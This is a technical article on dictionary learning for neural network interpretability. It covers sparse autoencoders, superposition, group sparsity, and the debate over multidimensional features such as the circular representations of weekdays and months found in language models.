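# Dictionary learning for multidimensional features: grouped, subspace and manifold-aware methods

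## Sparse autoencoders and the one-direction assumption

Dictionary learning describes data as combinations of a few elements from a large set, the dictionary. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use it to break internal states into parts they can name. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each internal state as a sum of a few fixed directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. This is reasonable for a concept that is present to some degree, such as text being in French, but the days of the week run in a cycle, which does not fit on one line. Since about 2024, several groups have proposed dictionaries whose elements are planes, blocks or regions, so that a single element can represent a concept of this kind.

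### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, a position is a word or a piece of a word. An activation with $m$ numbers is a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and one can ask which directions in that space are meaningful.

The axes of the space, which often correspond to single neurons, are mostly a poor guide to what the network represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. At most $m$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another, so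 with more features than that, some directions overlap. A reading along one of them then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this trade-off in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, and they varied how often the features occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost-perpendicular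 directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates the arithmetic with two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The first feature is read as the positive part of $h$ and the second as the negative part. This fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. The reading recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% when $p = 0.05$. A purely linear reading recovers at most half, however rare the features are. The gain comes from setting negative values to zero with the ReLU function, which a sparse autoencoder also uses.

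### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

These examples take for granted that a feature has a direction. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, a phrase whose current popularity *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to Elhage and colleagues. In symbols, the activation for an input $x$ is approximately

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j s_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

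where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $s_j(x)$ is a single number, the strength of that feature in the input. The strength may be a complicated function of the input; only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues give two sorts of reason for believing it. Word vectors support arithmetic of the kind "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". And since a layer consists mainly of linear maps, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, which it could not do with most other formats.

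Researchers do not agree on how to state the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which says that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, which says that all or nearly all are. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the assumption that features are stored linearly from the assumption that the next layer can read them linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of claims.

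A feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. For example, it could occupy a flat plane in activation space, which is linear but takes two numbers to describe. Shi and colleagues therefore list linearity and one-dimensionality as separate assumptions of dictionary learning. They interpret the circles that researchers have found for days and months as evidence against one-dimensional dictionary elements, but not against linearity. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which ordered circles also emerged when a network compressed and reconstructed features that were one-dimensional to begin with, so a circle in the activations is not enough to establish what the underlying features are.

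Doubts about the one-direction assumption are about as old as the method. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues remarked that features might be higher-dimensional "feature manifolds", and that some of these would have no unique description in terms of finitely many one-dimensional features.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of activities, one for each learned unit, or latent:

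$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and the offset that training finds for latent $i$. The decoder then adds up the latents' decoder directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity, together with a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2 .$$

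The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activities and lengthening its decoder vectors, without becoming any sparser. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

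Early papers call the latents themselves "features". Later work often avoids this term because it assumes that a latent matches something the network represents, which is what researchers want to find out.

Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- The L1 penalty, as above, charges for the total amount of activity, which drives weak latents to zero but also shrinks the ones that remain.
- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input.
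- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so that the average number of active latents is fixed while a complicated input may use more than a simple one.
- Matryoshka SAEs keep the BatchTopK rule and require nested portions of the dictionary, from a small first portion up to the whole, each to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which leaves the early latents responsible for general concepts.

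All of these rules penalize or count latents individually. Each latent has one direction and one non-negative activation, which can measure how strongly a feature is present but not where the input lies on a cycle.

### Splitting and absorption

Two well-known faults of SAEs occur even when every feature in the data is one-dimensional, so they should be distinguished from the problems SAEs have with curved features.

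Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary spreads one feature over several latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same one-layer model and looked at the latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that decode to ASCII text. In this case, there is some evidence that the bigger dictionary had resolved real distinctions, because the model's predictions after a digit differ from those after a letter.

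Splitting can also come from the training objective alone. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The data had two true features, but a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. A split latent is therefore weak evidence that the network itself represents the finer distinction.

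Absorption is a failure in which a feature's main latent does not activate because another latent carries its content. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B model that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It did so fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A second latent, specific to "short", activated instead, and its decoder direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the second latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction in total. When the researchers removed the component, the second latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

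The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose a general feature and a specific one have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the specific one never occurs without the general one. A dictionary that represents them separately needs two active latents when both are present, for a penalty of 2 under the loss above. If the specific latent's decoder also includes the general direction, the general latent can stay inactive on those inputs. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to the length of the combined decoder vector, $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and concluded that changing the size or the sparsity level would not eliminate it. Matryoshka training does reduce it. On Gemma-2-2B, according to figures collected by Shi and colleagues, it cut the absorption rate on the first-letter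 task from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

### Two ways to count dimensions

This literature loosely uses "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional set of points in activation space. A manifold has two kinds of dimension, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The subspace dimension is the number of independent directions needed to reach all of its points from the origin.

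A circle centered on the origin has intrinsic dimension one but spans two dimensions. For a fixed radius $r$, the angle $\theta$ is enough to locate any point $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$, but no single line contains the circle. If the circle is shifted away from the origin, perpendicular to its plane, it spans three dimensions. The closed curve $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$ also has intrinsic dimension one, but it spans four. A low intrinsic dimension therefore does not guarantee that a manifold fits in a small subspace, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity*. They explicitly assume that trained networks keep the spans small, because large subspaces would overlap and interfere.

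An SAE can cover a circle with a small, fixed set of latents whose directions span the plane. This takes at least three latents, because ReLU activations are never negative and two directions with non-negative weights reach only a wedge of the plane. Alternatively, the SAE can give each short arc its own latent, which is called tiling. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares tiling to blind men each touching one part of an elephant. The notion of an irreducible feature addresses whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane.

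### Sparsity over blocks

Statisticians and signal-processing researchers developed methods for sparsity over groups of coordinates well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Fel and colleagues trace the idea through several fields. Yuan and Lin's group lasso (2006) is a form of regression that keeps or discards whole groups of explanatory variables, which is useful when, for example, one categorical variable is encoded as a dozen columns. Eldar and Bölcskei (2009) studied block-sparse recovery, the reconstruction of a signal from few measurements when its non-zero entries come in known blocks. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's independent subspace analysis (2000) learned features from natural images that were subspaces instead of single directions. The length of the response within a subspace stayed roughly constant as the phase of a visual pattern shifted, as do the responses of complex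 cells in the visual cortex.

The common ingredient is a penalty on the lengths of blocks. Divide the list of activities $z$ into blocks $z_1, \dots, z_G$. The group norm is

$$\|z\|_{2,1} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \|z_g\|_2 ,$$

that is, the ordinary Euclidean length of each block, summed over the blocks. A stricter relative, $\|z\|_{2,0}$, simply counts the blocks that are not zero. With one coordinate per block, the group norm reduces to the L1 norm.

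Take two blocks of two coordinates each, and compare three codes:

| Block 1 | Block 2 | L1 norm | Group norm | Active blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (4, 0) | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| (5, 0) | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The L1 norm is 7 for both of the first two codes, so an L1 penalty does not favour either. The group norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ for the first and $3 + 4 = 7$ for the second, so a group penalty favours putting the activity into one block. If the directions in a block are perpendicular and of equal length, the first code, (3, 4), and the third, (5, 0), are points on the same circle. The group norm is 5 everywhere on this circle, while the L1 norm is 5 on the axes and rises to about 7.07 halfway between them. An L1 penalty therefore favours a dictionary with an axis wherever the data lie.

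Thresholding shows the same difference. An L1 penalty leads to algorithms that shrink each coordinate toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 3.5, the block (3, 4) becomes (0, 0.5), and its angle changes from about 53 degrees to 90. If the angle represented a day of the week, this would change the day. The corresponding rule for the group norm shrinks the block's length by 3.5, from 5 to 1.5, which gives (0.9, 1.2) and leaves the angle unchanged.

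Block sparsity means that few blocks are active at once, while the coordinates inside an active block vary freely. For the same number of active blocks, larger blocks can always reconstruct at least as much as smaller ones, so reconstruction error alone does not limit block size. The basic form of the penalty does not limit it either, because it takes block size as given.

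## Defining a feature that needs more than one dimension

Plotting any two unrelated features against each other gives a two-dimensional picture, so a definition of a multidimensional feature has to exclude pairs of one-dimensional features that merely share a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed a statistical definition that does this, and much subsequent work starts from it.

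### Reducible and irreducible features

Under this definition, a feature assigns a point in a low-dimensional space to every input on which it is active. Over many inputs, these points form a cloud. The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ turn each point $f$ into two groups of coordinates,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

that meet at least one of two conditions:

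- The feature is separable if $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The feature is a mixture if the cloud consists of two populations that never occur together, and one of them is lower-dimensional, with $b = 0$ throughout.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as a possible separable feature, because the two always occur together but are independent facts. Their example of a mixture is the language of a token, with one direction per language, since a token in French is not also in German.

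Real clouds are noisy and finite, so neither condition ever holds exactly. The authors therefore measure how close a cloud comes to each. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. It is zero for independent coordinates, so a low index means that the feature is close to separable. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

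$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

In two dimensions, a direction $v$ and an offset $c$ define a line. The index is the largest share of points that a narrow band around such a line can contain. The band's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line. A high index means that many points lie close to one line, which suggests a mixture.

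Estimating $S$ in two dimensions is simple because a single angle describes the rotation. Engels and colleagues center and rescale the cloud, clip it to a square six units wide, and sort the points into a grid of 40 by 40 bins. They compute the mutual information from the bin counts at each of 1,000 angles and keep the smallest value. For $M_\epsilon$, they search for the best band by gradient descent. The number of points inside a band changes in jumps as the band moves, so it gives no useful gradient. They therefore start with a blurred edge and sharpen it over 10,000 steps. For clouds with more dimensions, they approximate the definition by averaging the scores over a few planes, each spanned by two successive principal components (the directions along which the cloud varies most).

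### Three clouds compared

The two indices can be worked out by hand for some ideal shapes. The first cloud below is spread evenly around a circle centered on the origin. In the second, half the points are spread along one axis and half along a perpendicular axis. The third is a round Gaussian cloud.

| Cloud | Smallest mutual information | Fullest band at $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
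| Circle | infinite | about 22% | irreducible |
| Two axes | 1 bit | at least 50% | mixture |
| Round Gaussian | 0 | about 8% | separable |

On a circle of radius 1, the two coordinates are uncorrelated but far from independent. If the first is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8. Rotation does not make them independent, because a rotated circle is the same circle. Their mutual information is infinite because one continuous coordinate fixes the other up to its sign, but sorting points into bins keeps the estimate finite. A band through the center has a half-width of about 0.07 and contains only 4.5% of the points. The band that contains the most points lies near the edge, where the circle runs almost parallel to it. It extends from about 0.77 to 1 and contains an arc of 79 degrees, or 22% of the circle.

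With two axes, a band along either one contains all the points on that axis, plus any points on the other axis near the crossing. Mutual information alone would not reveal this. When the coordinates line up with the axes, a non-zero value of one means the other is zero, which is one bit of information, and Engels and colleagues treat half a bit or more as a sign that a feature is not separable. In the Gaussian cloud, by contrast, no band is crowded, but the coordinates are independent.

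The cutoffs are a matter of judgment. Engels and colleagues thought an artificial cloud with 17.84% of its points in the fullest band was unlikely to be a mixture, and another with 25.90% was likely to be one. The percentage for a perfect circle falls between these two. The researchers concede that their indices return "a possibly subjective 'degree' of reducibility".

The indices depend on the data as well as the network. If the sample contained only towns on a curved coastline, longitude would nearly determine latitude, and a feature that was separable for the whole country would look irreducible even though the network had not changed.

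### Sums of subspaces and sums of manifolds

Engels and colleagues use irreducible features to restate superposition. In their version, an activation $h$ is

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ holds the coordinates of feature $i$, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span its subspace. Most features are inactive on any given input and contribute zero. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular: the dot product of a unit vector from one and a unit vector from another never exceeds a small number $\delta$ in size. Features that are active together must also be statistically independent, or else they should count as one larger feature.

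Extra dimensions appear to be expensive. A $d$-dimensional space has room for about $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ nearly perpendicular directions, where $C$ is a constant. For subspaces of up to $k$ dimensions, Engels and colleagues could guarantee room for only about

$$\frac{1}{k}\, e^{C(d/k^2)\delta^2},$$

so going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. They infer that models will use multidimensional features only where a concept requires them. However, this is a lower bound for the case in which every feature has the maximum size, and it lies far below their upper bound, so the true cost may be smaller.

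This hypothesis gives each feature a subspace but does not describe the shape of the cloud inside it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make the shape explicit. In their "additive mixture of manifolds", an activation is a sum of points,

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} m_i , \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i ,$$

where $S$ is a small selection from a large stock of manifolds. The word "Tuesday" in a text about cooking might be a point on a weekday circle plus a point on a ray for cooking. Each manifold fits in a flat set of few dimensions, and superposition occurs when these dimensions add up to more than the activation space has. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues chose this model because it permits exact reasoning, and they do not assert that real networks satisfy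 it.

Their formula does not require the manifolds to be independent, and without some such condition the decomposition is ambiguous. For example, the sum of two circles in separate planes is a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, which could equally well be listed as a single manifold. Requiring features to be irreducible resolves this case, because if the two angles vary independently, the torus is separable and should count as two features.

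### Whether such features are "linear"

In their original abstract, Engels and colleagues defined the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that models compute with one-dimensional representations, so their title presented circles as non-linear. Chris Olah of Anthropic responded in a note in *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that his team's own definition, in the work on toy models, had conflated one-dimensionality with linearity. He gave two criteria for linearity in the mathematical sense: features combine by addition, and a feature becomes more intense by scaling.

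Features represented on a circle in a plane can still be linear, in the sense that they add and scale. The angle of a point on the circle determines its meaning, so scaling the point along a ray changes only the intensity. Olah considered this kind of linearity much more important than one-dimensionality. If some features turned out to be multidimensional, most interpretability work could adapt with little change, but if features did not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

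Engels and colleagues published the final version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025 under the title *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They describe the result as a refinement of the one-dimensional hypothesis and leave open whether models ever use representations in a way that requires them to be non-linear. The disagreement was thus mainly about a word and did not affect the evidence for circles.

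Olah also considered a third criterion, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity with little noise. This resembles what *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calls linear accessibility. This criterion is harder to satisfy on a manifold, because neighboring points lie in almost the same direction, so a linear function that reads one also responds to the other. Olah suspected that networks bend manifolds through extra dimensions to keep such points apart. If so, the small components that analysts tend to dismiss as noise could be essential to the geometry.

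### Why a simple concept may bend through many dimensions

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, developed this idea mathematically. They separate a feature's presence from its value:

$$h(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x).$$

Here $\rho_f(x) \geq 0$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present in input $x$, and $v_f(x)$ is a unit vector in the feature's subspace. The direction of $v_f(x)$ encodes the feature's value. In the standard hypothesis, $v_f$ is the same for every input.

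They define a feature without reference to the network, as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two. A feature that is only present or absent has a single value. Years form an interval, and dates form a loop on which 31 December is next to 1 January. Their first hypothesis is that values and directions match one to one and continuously. If so, the directions form a shape with the same topology as the concept, so an interval becomes a curve without breaks or crossings, and a loop becomes a closed curve without them. They checked this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbors and ranked the years by distance from 1900 along the links. The ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with calendar order.

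Their second hypothesis concerns distance. For nearby values $z$ and $z'$, it says that the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance $d$ between the values:

$$\cos\big(v(z), v(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0 .$$

Any path on the manifold is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding path in the concept. For a unit circle with distance measured along the arc, the cosine is about $1 - d^2/2$, so $g'(0) = -1/2$ and the factor is 1. This holds however the manifold bends, so every decade has the same length along the curve of years, even if the straight-line distance between its ends varies.

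Modell and colleagues attribute the bending to what later layers have to extract. For a value $z$ between 0 and 1, a short arc is enough if the next layer needs only $z$ itself. If it also needs $z^2$, $z^3$ and so on up to $z^p$, and has to obtain each by a linear projection, the curve can provide them all by winding through $p + 2$ dimensions. The circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, another open language model, likewise look flat in the usual two-dimensional plots but bend through a third dimension.

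An irreducible feature can have an intrinsic dimension of one. The curve $(t, t^2)$ is an example, because its second coordinate depends on its first and the curve has no straight segment that could be split off.

### Comparing rival shapes

A ring in a plot may owe something to the choice of projection, so it helps to test it against alternatives. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned this into a contest between shapes. Each activation $h_i$ has a label $y_i$, such as a date written as a fraction of the year. Each candidate shape specifies how far apart two labels should be, and four of the seven candidates show how much the predictions differ:

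| Shape | Distance for labels $\delta$ apart | 1 January to early July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$ | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 1 if the labels differ | 1 | 1 |

For each shape, the method finds the linear projection $W$, here into three dimensions, that minimizes

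$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(h_i - h_j)\|^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2 .$$

It then scores the projection on held-out activations. The score, called stress, is the squared error in the distances divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances, so lower is better. Because different shapes often have similar stress values, Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits on different splits of the data and preferred a shape only if it had the lowest average stress and differed significantly from every other shape.

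They applied the method to small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A circle fitted calendar dates best when the question was who had done something first, and clusters fitted best when it was about a season. Adding noise to the fitted subspace damaged the models' answers, while the same amount in random subspaces had almost no effect, which is evidence that the models use these subspaces. However, the method needs labels and can rank only the shapes the researcher proposes. Finding that a circle fits best also doesn't show whether the circle is one feature or the combined result of several.

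### A theory with only one-dimensional atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the second view. They assume that $h(x) = A\,z(x)$, where the columns of the dictionary $A$ are directions and $z(x)$ is a list of $M$ non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. They also assume that no combination of up to $2K$ directions nearly cancels out, and that the data contain a wide variety of feature combinations. From these assumptions they prove that the dictionary is essentially unique. No other exact dictionary can use fewer active features per input, and one with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. The atomic features are the elements of this dictionary.

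$M$ is unknown and probably far larger than the size of any SAE, so the definition cannot be checked directly. The testable part is a second theorem, under which an SAE that is too small but has a suitable sparsity level will recover the most common atoms instead of blends of atoms. An atom is certain to be recovered if its frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the summed frequencies of all the atoms that do not fit in the SAE.

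Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

- Common latents should persist as dictionaries grow. Of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
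- Dictionaries trained on different data should overlap. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
- Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. Average recovery at every level of three hierarchies, such as the first letters of words, was highest in the two largest sizes.

These results weaken the common view that SAE latents only become finer and less stable as dictionaries grow. They are evidence that stable directions exist in embedding models. The authors leave the internal layers of language models for later work.

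They argue that correlated strengths are enough to produce a curved manifold. For the 366 dates of the year, they kept only the strengths of twelve month-related latents and discarded the directions. The strengths alone reproduced the manifold visible in the raw embeddings. The strengths of eight color latents did the same for 374 colors. They picked these latents by inspection, so the examples show that the account is possible, not that it is generally true. An SAE that had tiled a single ring would also have twelve latents that respond in turn around the year.

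A flat circle around the origin conflicts with the theory's assumptions. Because strengths are non-negative, as in an SAE, covering the circle takes at least three directions. Any three directions in a plane can cancel one another, which the assumptions exclude whenever $K$ is 2 or more. A ring that winds through a dozen dimensions avoids this conflict because the month directions can then be independent. If manifolds bend as much as Modell and colleagues suggest, both descriptions may fit the same activations.

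### One feature or several correlated ones

A test that examines only activations can show that components depend on each other, but not why. Suppose twelve one-dimensional month features rise and fall in turn over the year, and together trace exactly the same ring as a single date feature. Both cases produce identical activations, so the separability index, the mixture index and the stress of a circle are also identical.

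Several one-dimensional features can look like a single multidimensional one. Features can be correlated simply because the things they describe occur together, and the experiments in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* produced ordered circles from such correlations. The SAE can also create the resemblance. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an artificial dataset with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with the correct number of active latents learned the features exactly, but when they allowed too few, it mixed correlated features into the same latents. Similar decoder directions, which researchers often use to find multidimensional features, can therefore be a side effect of excessive sparsity. Consistent with this, the median cosine similarity of Peng and colleagues' letter-prefix latents fell from 0.144 in an SAE with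 about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in a larger, less sparse one.

In a note for Anthropic, Olah proposes continuity as a criterion: if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favors a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found roughly this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday toward its neighbors on the circle. But separate Monday and Tuesday features, both partly active, would put a late Monday in the same place, so continuity is suggestive evidence at best.

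Olah also asks whether a manifold has a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that is especially natural for describing it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) shows why this is hard to settle. Its probe learns which functions of a known quantity a linear readout can best predict from the activations, and then which directions encode them. In Llama 2-7b, an open language model from Meta, the probe found that the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books are represented along a curve through several dimensions. The data determine the learned functions only up to a rotation. Modell chose a rotation that makes each function close to zero over most of its range, which separated the curve into approximate decades. The same procedure on a map of places in the United States separated out many individual states. The same manifold can therefore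 be described as a continuous timeline or as a handful of features such as "the 1970s", and both descriptions fit the activations equally well. Steering the model along the curve changed the years it gave, which shows that the model uses the curve, but this result does not favor either description.

A test of how the model uses a representation could go further, and Engels and colleagues sketch one in an appendix. The test replaces the part of an activation that lies in a given subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the model's answer always changes to the answer for that other prompt, the subspace contains everything the task requires. The representation is multidimensional for that task if the smallest subspace that passes the test has more than one dimension. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts and so cannot help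 to discover unknown features. The result also depends on the task. Naming the month three months after April requires the whole circle of months, but telling summer from winter could be done with a single axis of it.

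## Finding circles for days and months by clustering dictionary directions

The separability and mixture indices score a cloud of points, so a researcher must first find candidate clouds. Engels and colleagues looked for them in ordinary SAEs. They reasoned that an SAE would split a circle into many latents with similar decoder directions, so grouping similar directions would recover the circle.

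### The clustering method

In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Link every pair of decoder directions, and give each link a strength equal to the cosine similarity of the pair.
2. Cut all links weaker than a threshold $T$. Latents that remain connected, either directly or through a chain of other latents, form a cluster (a connected component, in the language of graph theory).
3. Run a large set of activations through the SAE and rebuild each one from the latents of a single cluster, with every other latent set to zero. Skip any activation on which the whole cluster is inactive.
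4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the rebuilt points. Then inspect the plots or compute the two indices.

The chains matter because directions on opposite sides of a circle are not similar. If seven directions are spaced evenly around a flat circle, neighbors are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while directions three steps apart have a similarity of −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the links between neighbors, and those links connect all seven. With five evenly spaced directions, neighbors have a similarity of only 0.31, so the same threshold would leave them all unlinked. The method therefore works on a flat circle only if the SAE represents it with directions that are fairly close together.

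Engels and colleagues also argue that different clusters span nearly perpendicular subspaces, as their version of superposition requires, because no direction in one cluster has a similarity above $T$ with any direction in another. But this threshold limits the similarity between subspaces only loosely, because it applies to pairs of individual directions. For example, a direction with a similarity of 0.49 to each of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.69 to the plane they span.

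For GPT-2 small, the researchers used spectral clustering, which divides the latents into a preset number of groups using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities. This was hard to run on the larger dictionaries for Mistral 7B, so they instead linked each direction to its two nearest neighbors, removed links with similarity below 0.5, and took the connected components as clusters. The weekday cluster appeared across a range of moderate thresholds. Very low thresholds merged everything into one cluster, and very high ones put each latent in its own cluster.

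### Why a circle should appear as a cluster

Sheridan Feucht, who later co-led a study of the same arithmetic tasks, calls the clustering claim "not super obvious" in *Notes on Geometry Papers*. Feucht points out that two perpendicular directions are enough to describe a plane, so one might expect an SAE to learn exactly two, with a similarity of zero.

The sparsity penalty explains why clustering can group the latents for a circle. If only two latents covered an irreducible feature, both would have to be active on nearly every input, because a feature that often left one inactive would be a mixture. The penalty for this would be high, but a large dictionary can reduce it by tiling the circle with latents, so that each input activates only those nearby. Latents for adjacent parts of the circle then have similar directions, so they stay connected after thresholding.

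Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial data. An SAE with two latents, trained on points from a single circle, used both latents for each point and shifted the result with its bias. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at a time. The researchers then placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 latents on points drawn from one circle or the other. Spectral clustering separated the latents into the two planes exactly. This was an easy case because no point combined the two circles and the researchers set the number of clusters to two.

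### What the search found

The team had Joseph Bloom's SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and trained its own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B, but it reported clusters for only one layer of each model.

| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer clustered | 7 | 8 |
| Latents | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
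| Clear circles | days, months, years of the 20th century | days, months |

In both models, the days and months appeared in calendar order. The circles were easiest to see in the second and third principal components (the third and fourth for years). The first component measured intensity, which also set the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues suggest the whole shape is better described as a cone. In Mistral, "weekend" appeared between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

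One of the researchers explained in a comment on Mendel's *SAE Feature Geometry Is Outside the Superposition Hypothesis* (2024) that the 500 GPT-2 clusters were the ones with the highest average similarity between their members, not a random sample. The dozen clusters that the researcher shortlisted as interesting were mostly simple scales and contrasts, such as the size of a number or "up" versus "down".

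The researchers found the circles by eye and only afterwards checked how the clusters scored on the indices. Ranked by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index, the GPT-2 clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. These are good ranks for an automatic filter, but they depend on how one combines the indices. When the researchers ranked the clusters separately on each index and used the worse of the two positions, days and years came 8th and 12th, but months dropped to 105th.

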